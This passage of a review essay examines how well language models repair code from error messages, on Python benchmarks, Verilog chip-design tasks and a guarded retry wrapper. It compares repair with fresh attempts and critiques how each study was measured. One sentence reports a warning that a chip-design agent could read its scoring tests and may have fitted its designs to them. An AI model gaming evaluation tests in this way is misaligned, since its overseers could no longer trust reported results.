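Arimbur ran a simpler loop on models from 2024 and 2025 and reported that all of them improved on both HumanEval and MBPP. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, improved without the extra training that earlier researchers had used to make small models repair code. The table shows each model's score before and after up to four repairs, and the share of failures repaired.

| Model | HumanEval | Failures repaired | MBPP | Failures repaired |
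|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% → 76.8% | 30% | 55.6% → 71.6% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% → 89.6% | 58% | 65.4% → 83.3% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% → 93.3% | 61% | 67.7% → 90.7% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% → 93.9% | 52% | 72.0% → 92.6% | 74% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% → 92.7% | 40% | 70.8% → 88.3% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% → 90.2% | 64% | 66.5% → 92.2% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% → 96.3% | 73% | 63.8% → 93.8% | 83% |

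Arimbur presents this as an update to the finding of Olausson and colleagues that repair could harm weaker models, but the two studies measured different things. Arimbur's loop could not lower a score, and almost any model would gain something from four more attempts. Olausson and colleagues measured harm relative to fresh attempts at the same budget. Even in that comparison, Code Llama, the weakest model, did better with repair than with fresh attempts on HumanEval.

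The share of failures repaired distinguishes the models much better than the gain does. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had equal gains on HumanEval, but Llama repaired the smallest share of its failures on both benchmarks and Gemini the largest. Among the other models, the share repaired does not follow first-attempt success. Qwen3 had the highest first-attempt success on HumanEval but repaired only 40% of its failures. It had just 20 failures, however, so each one changes the share by five percentage points.

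Some of these repairs may have required little debugging. The first prompt contained only the function's signature and description, while a Python error usually quotes the test that failed. The model therefore may not have seen exactly what the tests expected until it received the error. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.8% to 86.8% on MBPP after a single repair.

A small trial on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, gave similar results. Flash initially solved none of the 50 problems, which Arimbur attributes partly to the required input and output format, then solved eight through repair. Llama 3.1 8B repaired one of its 45 failures, raising its total from five to six. Arimbur notes that relative gains were larger than on HumanEval, but Llama's was large only because its starting score was so low.

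Arimbur also tested whether models repair more code when the prompt asks them to diagnose the error first. The standard prompt gave the error and asked for a corrected function. Another prompt asked the model to reason about what the error showed, what caused it and how to fix it. Within two repair attempts on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 77% of its failures with the reasoning prompt and 35% with the standard one. The figures were 71% and 30% for Qwen3, and 34% and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models apparently had diagnostic ability that the standard prompt did not bring out. The small model gained little, which is consistent with it being unable to find the causes. Each figure comes from a single run, and even the 70B model's first-attempt scores varied by three points between runs.

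### Which errors models repair

Across Arimbur's models, about 77% of name errors on HumanEval were successfully repaired, compared with about 66% of syntax errors and 45% of failed assertions. A name error means that the program uses a variable or function that does not exist. A failed assertion means that the program ran but returned the wrong answer. On MBPP, whose problems are shorter, about 63% of failed assertions were repaired.

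McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, found a similar order in models with one to three billion parameters. Depending on the set-up, the models fixed 50–67% of name errors and 4–24% of failed assertions on HumanEval. On MBPP the ranges overlapped, at 25–55% and 7–35%. McAndrews attributes the difference to the content of the error messages. A name error identifies the missing name and the line that uses it, whereas "expected 5, got 3" gives only a symptom. The small models trailed Arimbur's larger ones by much more on failed assertions than on name errors, so model ability seems to matter most when the model has to diagnose the fault itself.

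Failed assertions were the most common first error in all seven of Arimbur's models, so retry loops less often supplied the most helpful error messages.

A high repair rate does not prove that the error message caused the repair, because many name errors are slips, such as a forgotten import, that a fresh attempt might avoid. Neither study reports how often fresh attempts solved the problems in each category. Explicit messages also did not always work. On two HumanEval problems, every model McAndrews tested used the same non-existent name and kept using it after the error message included it.

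### What greedy decoding does to the comparison

Arimbur did compare repair with fresh attempts for four models on HumanEval, allowing five attempts each way:

| Model | Repair | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the two columns differ in temperature as well as feedback. The repair loop used greedy decoding (temperature zero), in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Fresh attempts need some randomness, so Arimbur drew them at temperature 0.8.

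Greedy decoding could bias the result in either direction. It probably gives repair a better first draft, since a model's most probable program is often better than one sampled at temperature 0.8. But if the model returned a program unchanged, the next prompt would be identical and every remaining attempt would produce the same program. Some randomness would allow later attempts to differ. A cleaner test starts both methods from the same failed programs and samples both at the same temperature, as Verma did in placebo-controlled tests of small code models.

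The differences are also small, at five problems for Llama 3.1 8B, six for Scout and four for the 70B model. The first-attempt scores of Scout and the 70B model varied by about as much between Arimbur's sessions.

Arimbur's other claim, that repair always used fewer tokens, depends on how the experiment counted them. For Llama 3.1 8B, repair used 195,000 tokens and fresh sampling used 219,000. Repair stopped at the first success, which works out to 341 attempts of about 570 tokens each. Fresh sampling apparently drew all five programs for every problem, or 820 attempts of about 270 tokens each. A wrapper that makes fresh attempts would also stop when one passed. If it needed 341 attempts as well, it would use about 91,000 tokens, less than half as many as repair used.

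### Stronger critics on contest problems

Code Llama gained a lot from GPT-4's critiques, but newer models working on harder problems may not gain as much from a good critic. *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) paired two solvers, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with three critics: Mistral's code model Codestral, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The solvers attempted 167 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, and 200 intermediate problems from the contest site Codeforces. The system submitted each program to the site's automatic judge. After a failure, the critic explained how to fix the program without rewriting it, and the solver tried again, up to three times.

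| Solver | Critic | ICPC problems solved | Failures repaired | Codeforces problems solved | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Codestral | 15 → 31 | 11% | 18 → 42 | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | 15 → 34 | 13% | 20 → 47 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 15 → 38 | 15% | 19 → 52 | 18% |
| GPT-5 | Codestral | 39 → 85 | 36% | 42 → 73 | 20% |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | 39 → 87 | 38% | 44 → 77 | 21% |
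| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39 → 90 | 40% | 41 → 82 | 26% |

The critics ranked in the same order for both solvers on both problem sets, so DeepSeek-R1 was probably the best critic, but its advantage was small. On Codeforces, none of the differences between critics for the same solver was statistically significant, while the average 15-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 clearly was. GPT-4 with the best critic still scored far below GPT-5 with the worst.

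Tabassum and colleagues write that weaker solvers benefit disproportionately, because GPT-4's ICPC score rose by 153% with DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-5's rose by 131% with it. But GPT-5 repaired a larger share of its failures, 40% compared with GPT-4's 15%, even though the problems it had failed were presumably harder.

This is weaker evidence for the value of a good critic than the earlier experiment gave, but it does not contradict that experiment. The three critics may differ less than GPT-4 and Code Llama did. No solver criticised its own programs either, so the results cannot show how much any critic added. The problems probably also matter, since a solver that has chosen the wrong algorithm may need to write an entirely new program. Even in the best pairing on Codeforces, only 9.6% of critiques led directly to an accepted program. McAndrews found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters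 could write the first drafts as well as one with three billion, provided the larger model did the repairs. In that set-up, as in A-ProS, the ability of the model that wrote the revised code mattered most.

In a further test on 47 problems, with DeepSeek-R1 as critic, GPT-5 solved 19 when the conversation kept all earlier attempts and critiques, and 14 when it kept only the latest failure. After a failed repair, the judge gave the same kind of verdict as before in 12% of cases with the full history and 42% without it. Tabassum and colleagues conclude that memory, and not repeated sampling alone, explains the improvement. But the study compared two forms of repair and included no fresh attempts.

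### One repair on mathematical code

In *FindStatBench*, Dan (2026) found smaller gains from repair for a stronger model. Each of the benchmark's 2,329 tasks is to write a short Python function that computes a number from a mathematical object, such as a permutation or a graph, or converts one object into another. The prompt describes the rule and gives up to five examples, and hidden cases test the function. If a program failed any of the examples, the model got one chance to repair it, given the failed inputs, the expected outputs and the program's outputs.

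Qwen3-235B, a mid-ranking model on this benchmark, rose from 37.8% to 42.7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best open model in the study, rose from 49.3% to 50.9%. The gains are about 8% and 3% of their failures, so the stronger model repaired a smaller share here. Both shares are far below those on HumanEval and MBPP. The tasks are harder, and the models had only one repair attempt. The feedback also added less new information, because the model had already seen the examples in its first prompt. Qwen's second program did better than its first on 385 tasks but worse on 274.

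Dan attributes the smaller gain of gpt-oss-120b to diminishing returns, but many of the model's failures came from its token limit. It reasons before it answers, and on 557 tasks it reached the limit of 4,000 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,000 for those tasks gained 2.8 points, more than the repair did. An error message is of little use to a model that ran out of tokens, so this result is weak evidence on whether stronger models are worse at using feedback.

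Fresh attempts also did well here. On a subset of 497 tasks, one attempt by Qwen succeeded 37.0% of the time, and at least one of five succeeded on 46.9% of tasks. The fairer comparison for one draft and one repair is two fresh attempts. Dan reports how many tasks Qwen solved in exactly one, two, three, four or all five attempts, and from those counts the pass@k estimator gives 41.8% for two. That gain of 4.8 points is practically the same as the 4.9 from repair. The comparison somewhat favours fresh attempts, because pass@k assumes a checker that can identify the right program, while the repair procedure had only the five examples. Even so, there is no sign that the error information helped Qwen more than a second try would have.

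### Whether the threshold has moved

Small models seem to have become better at repair. Olausson and colleagues found that 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs on HumanEval passed, compared with 22.4% of GPT-3.5's and 49.6% of GPT-4's. In Arimbur's first round of repairs, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 10 of 54 failures (19%), which puts it near GPT-3.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 15 of 22 (68%). The comparison is loose because Olausson and colleagues sampled many repairs for each problem, which gave more weight to the hardest problems, where the most programs had failed, while Arimbur counted each failed problem once.

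If there is a threshold, it has moved down for short Python problems with clear tests, but it has not disappeared, because the same Llama model repaired almost nothing on LiveCodeBench. Most of the apparent reversal between 2023 and 2026 comes from how the results were measured. Arimbur's headline result compares a repair loop with a single attempt, and a loop that stops at the first success will nearly always do better. When repair is instead compared with fresh attempts, as Olausson and colleagues did, Llama 3.1 8B is the only one of Arimbur's four models that does worse with repair. This would be expected if there were a threshold, but the difference was five problems, and the repairs and fresh attempts were run at different temperatures.

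## Compiler and simulator messages in chip design

Python error messages are common in the text models learn from. Chip design offers a test with messages that are probably much rarer. Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, which looks like a programming language but specifies which values a circuit stores and how they change at each tick of a clock. A Verilog compiler reports faults such as syntax errors and undeclared signals. A simulator then runs the circuit on test inputs, and a program called a testbench compares the outputs with those of a correct reference design. If they differ, a typical report gives the number of wrong samples for each output and the time of the first mismatch, but not the faulty line.

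### AutoChip's tree search

Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback*, tested whether models could repair their own Verilog from these messages alone. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the industry's term for chip design software.) Their system, AutoChip, samples k candidate designs from a model and scores each one. A response without a Verilog module scores −2, a design that fails to compile scores −1, and one that compiles with warnings scores −0.5. A design that runs in the simulator scores the share of output samples it gets right.

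If no candidate is fully correct, AutoChip sends the best one back to the model with its compiler or simulator messages and asks for k new candidates. It repeats this for up to d rounds, continuing from the best candidate of the latest round. An earlier version revised a single draft repeatedly, and its success depended heavily on the first draft. In trials with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5-Turbo, sending the whole history worked about as well as sending only the latest design and its messages, so the other runs used the shorter prompt.

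With k = 5 and d = 10, the model writes up to k(d + 1) = 55 designs. The control was 55 fresh attempts by the same model. Both methods were tested on the Human and Machine versions of the VerilogEval benchmark. People wrote the task descriptions for the 156 Human problems, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote those for the 143 Machine problems from the correct designs.

| Model | Human, fresh attempts | Human, with feedback | Machine, fresh attempts | Machine, with feedback |
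|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 84.0% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% | 71.1% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.1% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 66.7% | 85.3% | 86.0% |

Blocklove and colleagues conclude that feedback was consistently better than fresh attempts only for GPT-4o, the most capable of the four models. The 5.8% increase in their abstract is feedback's lead over fresh attempts with GPT-4o on the Human version, which was 5.8 percentage points, or nine problems. Extra attempts without feedback contributed much more, raising the share of these problems GPT-4o solved from 61.5% with one attempt to 78.2% with 55.

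The pattern mostly holds with fewer attempts. With 30 attempts, GPT-4o did better with feedback on both versions, and the other three models did slightly worse with it on both. With ten attempts, GPT-4o gained 7.7 points from feedback on the Machine version but lost 2.6 on the Human version, so "consistently" is a little too strong. Chance also affects these scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 87.4% of the Machine problems with 30 fresh attempts but only 85.3% with 55, so differences of about two points mean little.

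The smaller models may still have made some use of the messages. AutoChip's experiments had no placebo feedback, so their results cannot separate that benefit from the harm of seeing a failed design.

Blocklove and colleagues also used the smaller models for every round except the last, which they gave to GPT-4o. With one round of five drafts and one of five repairs, GPT-4o solved 72.4% of the Human problems when it repaired its own drafts, 71.2% when it repaired GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 74.4% when it repaired Haiku's. Which model wrote the first drafts hardly mattered, as in McAndrews's experiments with small Python models. But GPT-4o solved 69.9% with five fresh attempts, so the drafts and messages may have added little.

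### Familiarity with the messages

Blocklove and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had trouble relating error messages and simulation times to the design, and that models would probably need instruction on these specific messages. Xu, Schwachhofer and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)*, a survey that Blocklove co-wrote. They think the models had probably seen too little training text on what the tools' messages mean and how to fix the errors, and that only the most capable model could work this out for itself.

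If this explanation is right, the capability threshold depends partly on familiarity, and a model could be above it for Python and below it for Verilog. That would fit the results on Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 could hardly use exact error messages once unrelated words had replaced the familiar names. But neither paper tested the explanation, and it suits compiler errors, which can use terms a model has rarely seen, better than AutoChip's simulator reports, which are almost plain English (for example, "Output done has 524 mismatches"). The difficulty with these reports is tracing a wrong output at a certain time back to the line that caused it, which takes knowledge of how circuits behave.

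Compiler errors seem easier to fix than functional errors, where the circuit compiles but behaves wrongly. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026) reports that *RTLFixer*, a 2024 system that combined compiler messages with repair advice retrieved from a library, resolved 98.5% of the compilation errors in its dataset. Fixing functional errors takes more than compiler messages. *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) distinguishes lacking specialised programming knowledge from misreading the specification, and finds that the main obstacle to writing correct designs is a weak understanding of circuit concepts. A model with that weakness would probably also struggle to diagnose a failed simulation, even after seeing many error messages.

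A better test would give the same model more experience with the messages. *MechMem-RTL* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with a library of 53 records from earlier successful repairs. Each record links a compiler or simulator message to the cause of the fault and the edit that fixed it. For instance, one record connects many mismatches on an output to a register that shifted its bits in the wrong direction. The system added a record to the prompt only if its message matched the current failure.

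Six models each had two attempts to repair each of 48 faulty designs. They succeeded in 109 of 288 cases with the usual messages alone and in 180 with the library. Kimi-K2.5 rose from 12 repairs to 33, Qwen3-Coder-Next from 8 to 23, and GPT-5.2 from 22 to 36. Kimi's gap to GPT-5.2 narrowed from ten repairs to three, as one would expect if unfamiliarity with the messages had been holding Kimi back. However, the library's records also contained fixes that had worked on similar faults, and these may have helped the models more than learning what the messages meant.

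Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPilot*, provide evidence that familiarity is not the only limit. They asked three models to repair a set of faulty designs from NVIDIA's CVDP benchmark and varied what the prompt contained besides the faulty design:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and output mismatches | 34% | 57% | 74% |
| The same, plus the location of the bug | 43% | 69% | 83% |
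| The same, plus the location and matching code from a correct model | 51% | 86% | 91% |

In the last row, the model has little need to interpret a simulator report, because the prompt points to the faulty region and includes a correct version of its logic in Python. Even with this help, GPT-3.5-Turbo repaired fewer designs than GPT-4o did from the mismatches alone, because it could not always turn a diagnosis into working Verilog. GPT-4o had the same problem on some designs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 fixed several of these with largely the same information, including a 32-bit adder whose repair required reasoning about how several stages interact over time.

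Familiarity therefore explains at most part of the result from 2024. This explanation is most plausible for compiler errors and for models that can already fix the fault. Developers have begun to build this familiarity through training. The training data for *InCoder-32B* (2026), a model for industrial code, includes failed attempts with the tools' messages and the corrected solutions.

### A small model in a heavy pipeline

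A July 2026 benchmark seems to suggest that model size hardly matters. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 50 small design tasks. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, produced designs that passed simulation in 60.7% of runs, compared with 59.3% for Llama-3-8B and 35.3% for StarCoder2-7B, which specialises in code.

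The models worked inside a pipeline that constrained the prompt, corrected the output with fixed rules, and then returned error messages for up to six rounds. Chakravertty and colleagues built the pipeline in stages and measured most of them, so the effects of the rules and the feedback can be compared. The table omits stages 4–6 and 11, which mostly changed the set of models or added features unrelated to feedback.

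| Stage | Main change | Valid syntax | Passed simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt with a few examples | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Exact module name, connections and language rules added to the prompt | 20.0% | 0% |
| 3 | Rule-based correction of the output | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| 7 | Harder set of 20 tasks | 29.4% | 20.0% |
| 8 | Templates for state machines | 63.3% | 46.1% |
| 9 | Feedback loop | 67.8% | 48.9% |
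| 10 | Expansion to 50 tasks | 69.6% | 48.7% |
| 12 | More help with state machines | 70.4% | 51.8% |

On the same 20 tasks, the templates raised the simulation pass rate by 26.1 points and the feedback loop raised it by 2.8. With three models and three runs per task, 2.8 points is five more successes in 180 runs. Those five may not be due to feedback, because stage 9 also introduced software that repaired missing declarations without the model. Such a small gain is also weak evidence because the pass rate rose from 30.0% to 56.7% between stages 3 and 4, although the only addition listed was the measurement of running times.

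The pipeline's rules were therefore responsible for most of the success, because they supplied the correct module name, list of connections and, for some tasks, much of the design's structure. Chakravertty and colleagues reasonably conclude that the workflow can matter as much as model size for small, fully specified circuits. But TinyLlama's score does not show that it could use error messages, because the study does not report how much each model gained from the loop. The final additions, which included more detailed feedback, did not raise Llama-3-8B's simulation pass rate above the 61.3% it had reached in stage 11, just before them.

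### The turnstile

Chakravertty and colleagues report that feedback helped with syntax but not with the logic of state machines. A state machine is a circuit that is in one of several states and moves between them according to its inputs. One task was a turnstile controller with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin should unlock the turnstile, and a push should lock it again after someone goes through.

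The generated design handled the coin correctly, but its rule for a push in the unlocked state set the next state to "unlocked" instead of "locked". This one-word error would leave the turnstile open after the first coin until someone reset the circuit.

The pipeline compared the design's signals with those of the reference and found the first difference at clock cycle 4. A formal equivalence checker, which compares two designs mathematically, confirmed that their states did not match. The model received this feedback but kept writing state machines with similar errors.

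Chakravertty and colleagues say the feedback was too imprecise because it reported a mismatch at cycle 4 without identifying the faulty transition. They did not test feedback that identified the transition. But finding it required only a short inference, since the turnstile stayed unlocked after a push and only one line of the design controls what a push does in that state. More probably, the model could not trace the mismatch to the rule that caused it. Unfamiliar messages are not a convincing explanation, because the report concerns ordinary signal values and the turnstile is a standard textbook example. The pipeline also ran at temperature zero, which makes such repetition more likely.

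### Newer models

Current frontier models solve far more of these problems, and most systems built on them include a feedback loop. Eryilmaz (2026), in *CHIPCRAFTBRAIN*, used Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a library of design knowledge and sorted, annotated error messages. In its best run, the system solved 154 of the 156 problems in VerilogEval-Human, 133 of them in the first round, which left only 23 for feedback to improve. Eryilmaz estimates that the loop adds about 15 points, but the comparison is with a single attempt, so it doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra tries.

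In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) let a GPT-5.3 agent edit files, run the tests and read the simulator's messages and logs for as many rounds as it needed. Across several sets of chip-design tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.8% after the first round to 100%, excluding one task with a faulty test. The slowest category, completing partly written designs, started at 3.2% and took 82 rounds and 56 million tokens.

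Without a comparison with fresh attempts, these results do not show how much the messages contributed. Yu and colleagues also warn that the agent could read the results of the tests used to score it, and might have fitted its designs to those tests. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends scoring repairs with tests the model has not seen, and reporting what feedback it received and how many rounds it had.

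The most direct evidence on current models comes from *REFORGE* (Hossain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), which gave three models 21 faulty designs and counted a run as successful if it produced at least one repair that passed the checks. The basic prompt contained only the faulty design and a request to fix it. The second prompt added a description of the design's structure, the suspicious regions, a short record of the failure and suggested kinds of change. The third also gave the reason the previous round's repair had failed, with a counterexample where one was available.

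| Model | Basic prompt | With context | With context and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Total, out of 63 | 32 | 45 | 51 |

The full prompt used 47% more tokens than the basic one, so part of the overall gain may come from extra computation. The step from context to diagnosis is a fairer comparison because it used only about 13% more tokens, and it added six successful runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.6 apparently used the explanation of their failed repairs. Sonnet gained the most from the context but nothing from the explanation. With one run per design, the differences between models are uncertain, but a current model evidently does not always benefit from an additional message.

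## Guards and retries around thirteen small models

In the chip-design pipeline that Chakravertty and colleagues built around small models, fixed rules helped much more than the feedback loop, which added little. In *Managing the Stochastic*, Thompson (2025) derives a formula for how many attempts to allow before giving up, and tests a retry wrapper on small open models. Thompson's formula shows that retries can reach any level of reliability, provided that the model always has some minimum chance of success. We can use Thompson's results to check that condition and to estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra attempts alone.

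### The wrapper and its tasks

In Thompson's design, ordinary software controls the workflow and the model only writes the content. Each step pairs a request to the model with a guard, which checks that the output is valid Python and then runs unit tests on it for up to 60 seconds. If a check fails, the workflow stays at the same step, and the software adds the failed program and its error trace to the next prompt. Failures accumulate in the prompt until an output passes, after which the software clears them and moves to the next step. If nothing passes within the retry limit, which Thompson set at three, the workflow stops.

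The models had to write three programs: a cache that discards the least recently used item when full, a template engine, and a password validator whose rules involve prime numbers. The template engine was harder for most models than the password validator. Thompson had expected the validator to be hardest because of the arithmetic, and the cache to be easy because models have seen many copies of it in training.

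The models had between 1.3 and 15 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation at temperature 0.7. Thompson lists fifteen models but reports results for thirteen. Each success rate comes from 50 trials.

Thompson calls a model qualified if, when given only the task, it consistently returns output that the software can parse. In practice, the model has to put its code inside a Markdown code block, so a model that writes correct code without the markers does not qualify. This requirement is meant to avoid blaming the wrapper for the failures of models that cannot follow instructions. But every model received the same prompt without its usual chat format, so some may have broken the rule for reasons unrelated to programming.

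The table gives each model's success rate with one attempt and with the guarded loop.

| Model | Template engine | Cache | Password validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 15B | 60% → 100% | 86% → 100% | 0% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 86% → 100% | 98% → 100% | data corrupted |
| Phi4 14B | 8% → 26% | 100% → 100% | 98% → 100% |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 56% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 76% → 100% |
| Granite-Code 8B | 50% → 76% | 60% → 98% | 58% → 94% |
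| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70% → 98% | 92% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4% → 18% | 48% → 98% | 50% → 96% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B | near zero | 60% → 58% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8% → 42% | 96% → 100% | 92% → 100% |
| Granite-Code 3B | not reported | 80% → 98% | 36% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | near zero | 74% → 98% | 14% → 52% |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B | near zero | 62% → 98% | 24% → 36% |
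| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | near zero | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

"Near zero" means 0–2% with one attempt and 0–6% with the loop. Thompson concludes that "guards cannot compensate for fundamental reasoning deficits" and that a model needs enough ability to use the feedback. Thompson argues that above that level, a good wrapper can substitute for a larger model.

### Qualified for one task, unqualified for another

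The same model can do very well on one task and fail on another. Phi4 almost always solved the cache and the password validator on the first attempt, but solved the template engine only 8% of the time. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B reached 98% on the cache but stayed near zero on the template engine. Thompson therefore recommends testing a model on each task before putting it behind a guard.

This advice is sound, but it changes what "qualified" means. Thompson's original rule is about formatting, and a model that can format its code for the cache can presumably format it for the template engine. When Thompson calls Phi4-Mini qualified for the cache but unqualified for the password validator, the word means little more than that the model sometimes succeeds at the task. First attempts don't reliably show which models are qualified either, because StarCoder2 and Phi4-Mini both started at 0% on the password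 validator, and StarCoder2 reached 66%.

Small models can fail at realistic software tasks however specific the feedback is. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) tested two models of about eight billion parameters on ten bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench-lite, a benchmark built from real code repositories, and neither model solved any. One of them, a reasoning model, could retry after the software rejected a malformed patch. The retry prompt included the failed output and precise advice, such as to use real line numbers or exact file paths from the repository, but the model did not recover any patches.

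### How many attempts ten steps need

Thompson's formula rests on one assumption: whatever the prompt contains, the model has a probability of at least e of producing an output that passes the guard. The probability that R attempts all fail is then at most

(1 − e)^R.

A workflow with K steps succeeds only if every step does, so its reliability is at least [1 − (1 − e)^R]^K. Setting this equal to a target T and solving for R gives the number of attempts to allow at each step:

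R ≥ ln(1 − T^(1/K)) / ln(1 − e).

For a ten-step workflow to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed with probability 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999, so it can fail only about once in a thousand runs.

| Lowest chance of passing, e | Attempts to allow per step |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 687 |
| 0 | no finite number |

Most steps would finish well before reaching these limits. At e = 0.3 a step takes 3.3 attempts on average, and at e = 0.01 it takes about 100. The limit still has to be high, because the whole workflow stops if any step runs out of attempts. With only four attempts per step and e = 0.3, each step would succeed 76% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 6% of the time.

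A small trial cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table. A model with a 1% chance of success would fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time, so 50 failures in 50 trials do not prove that e is zero. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since few engineers would allow 687 attempts at one step.

### Comparing the gains with independent attempts

Thompson compares the guarded loop only with a single attempt, not with fresh retries or placebo feedback. The pass@k formula can partly replace the missing fresh-retry control by predicting how often fresh retries would have succeeded. It suits these data better than a benchmark average because each success rate here is for one model on one task.

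The prediction depends on how many attempts the loop allowed. Thompson's pseudocode would stop after three attempts, but the results suggest the limit was four, a first attempt and three retries. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B never solved the cache task and averaged 3.94 "retries" per trial, which is possible only if the limit was higher than three. In a later experiment with two steps, models that never passed the second step averaged exactly 5.0 attempts, which fits one attempt at the first step and four at the second. The average retries column therefore seems to count failed attempts.

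With four attempts, the formula predicts a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)^4, where p is the success rate for a single attempt. The table compares this with Thompson's results for nine combinations of model and task, including the five where the prediction was furthest off.

| Model and task | One attempt | Predicted for four | Guarded loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder 9B, template | 56% | 96% | 98% |
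| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, password | 50% | 94% | 96% |
| Granite-Code 3B, password | 36% | 83% | 80% |
| Phi4 14B, template | 8% | 28% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, template | 8% | 28% | 42% |
| Granite-Code 8B, template | 50% | 94% | 76% |
| Yi-Coder 1.5B, password | 24% | 67% | 36% |
| Phi4-Mini 3.8B, cache | 60% | 97% | 58% |
| StarCoder2 15B, password | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Thompson gives separate figures for 33 combinations, and in 28 of them the loop came within seven points of the prediction. Four independent attempts would explain Yi-Coder's rise from 56% to 98% on the template engine, so that rise is not strong evidence for feedback. In some of these cases, the error messages may have helped while the failed programs in the prompt did some harm, but the data give no reason to assume either effect.

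The models near zero on the template engine also fit the formula. At a success rate of 2%, at least one of four attempts should succeed about 8% of the time, and these models reached 0–6%. The result does not show a separate threshold for using feedback, because models that could use error messages only as a signal to retry would produce the same numbers. Thompson, however, reads the models' lack of improvement as a clear capability threshold.

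With 50 trials, all these predictions are rough. Yi-Coder's 28 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 69%, for which the formula predicts 89–99%. The model's results can also vary a lot. The web page for Thompson's AtomicGuard software, *A Dual-State Agent Framework for reliable LLM code generation with guard-validated loops*, lists its success rate on the template task as 35% for one attempt and 90% with the guard. Starting from 35%, the formula predicts 82%.

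Thompson also argues that the loop takes less computation than independent sampling, because it used 1.2–1.6 times the computation of a single attempt for qualified models, while drawing five samples uses five times that of a single attempt. Like Arimbur's token counts, this comparison assumes that fresh sampling continues after a program has passed. If a guard stopped sampling at the first pass, Yi-Coder's fresh retries on the template task would take about 1.7 attempts on average.

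### Two results the formula misses

Retries added almost nothing to Phi4-Mini's success rate on the cache task. It succeeded in 30 of 50 trials (60%) without retries and in 58% with the retry loop. The slight drop is chance, since the two figures come from separate trials. Four independent attempts would have done much better. Even if the model's true success rate on a single attempt was 46%, near the low end of what 30 successes in 50 trials allow, at least one of the four would have succeeded about 92% of the time.

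The number of failed attempts supports this reading. Phi4-Mini averaged 1.80 failed attempts over 50 guarded trials, or 90 in total. If the 21 unsolved trials each used all four attempts, they account for 84 of these, leaving six for the 29 solved trials. At least 23 of the solved trials would then have succeeded on the first attempt, and retries would have helped in at most six.

Thompson suggests that the model may have overfitted to the feedback or become worse at following instructions while correcting errors. It may also have anchored on the failed programs, since each new prompt contained all of them. The prompts grew with every failure, and small models may handle long prompts badly. There may also have been a fault in the runs. On the password task, Phi4-Mini failed every trial but averaged only 2.18 failed attempts, so many of those trials must have ended early. If trials also ended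 early on the cache task, the model did not always get its four attempts.

By contrast, fresh retries would not explain StarCoder2's result on the password validator. A model that fails 50 times in a row could have a true success rate of about 6%, but four attempts at that rate would succeed only 22% of the time, far below 66%. Thompson's explanation is that guards can "bootstrap reasoning" in models that understand a problem's structure but make mistakes in the computation.

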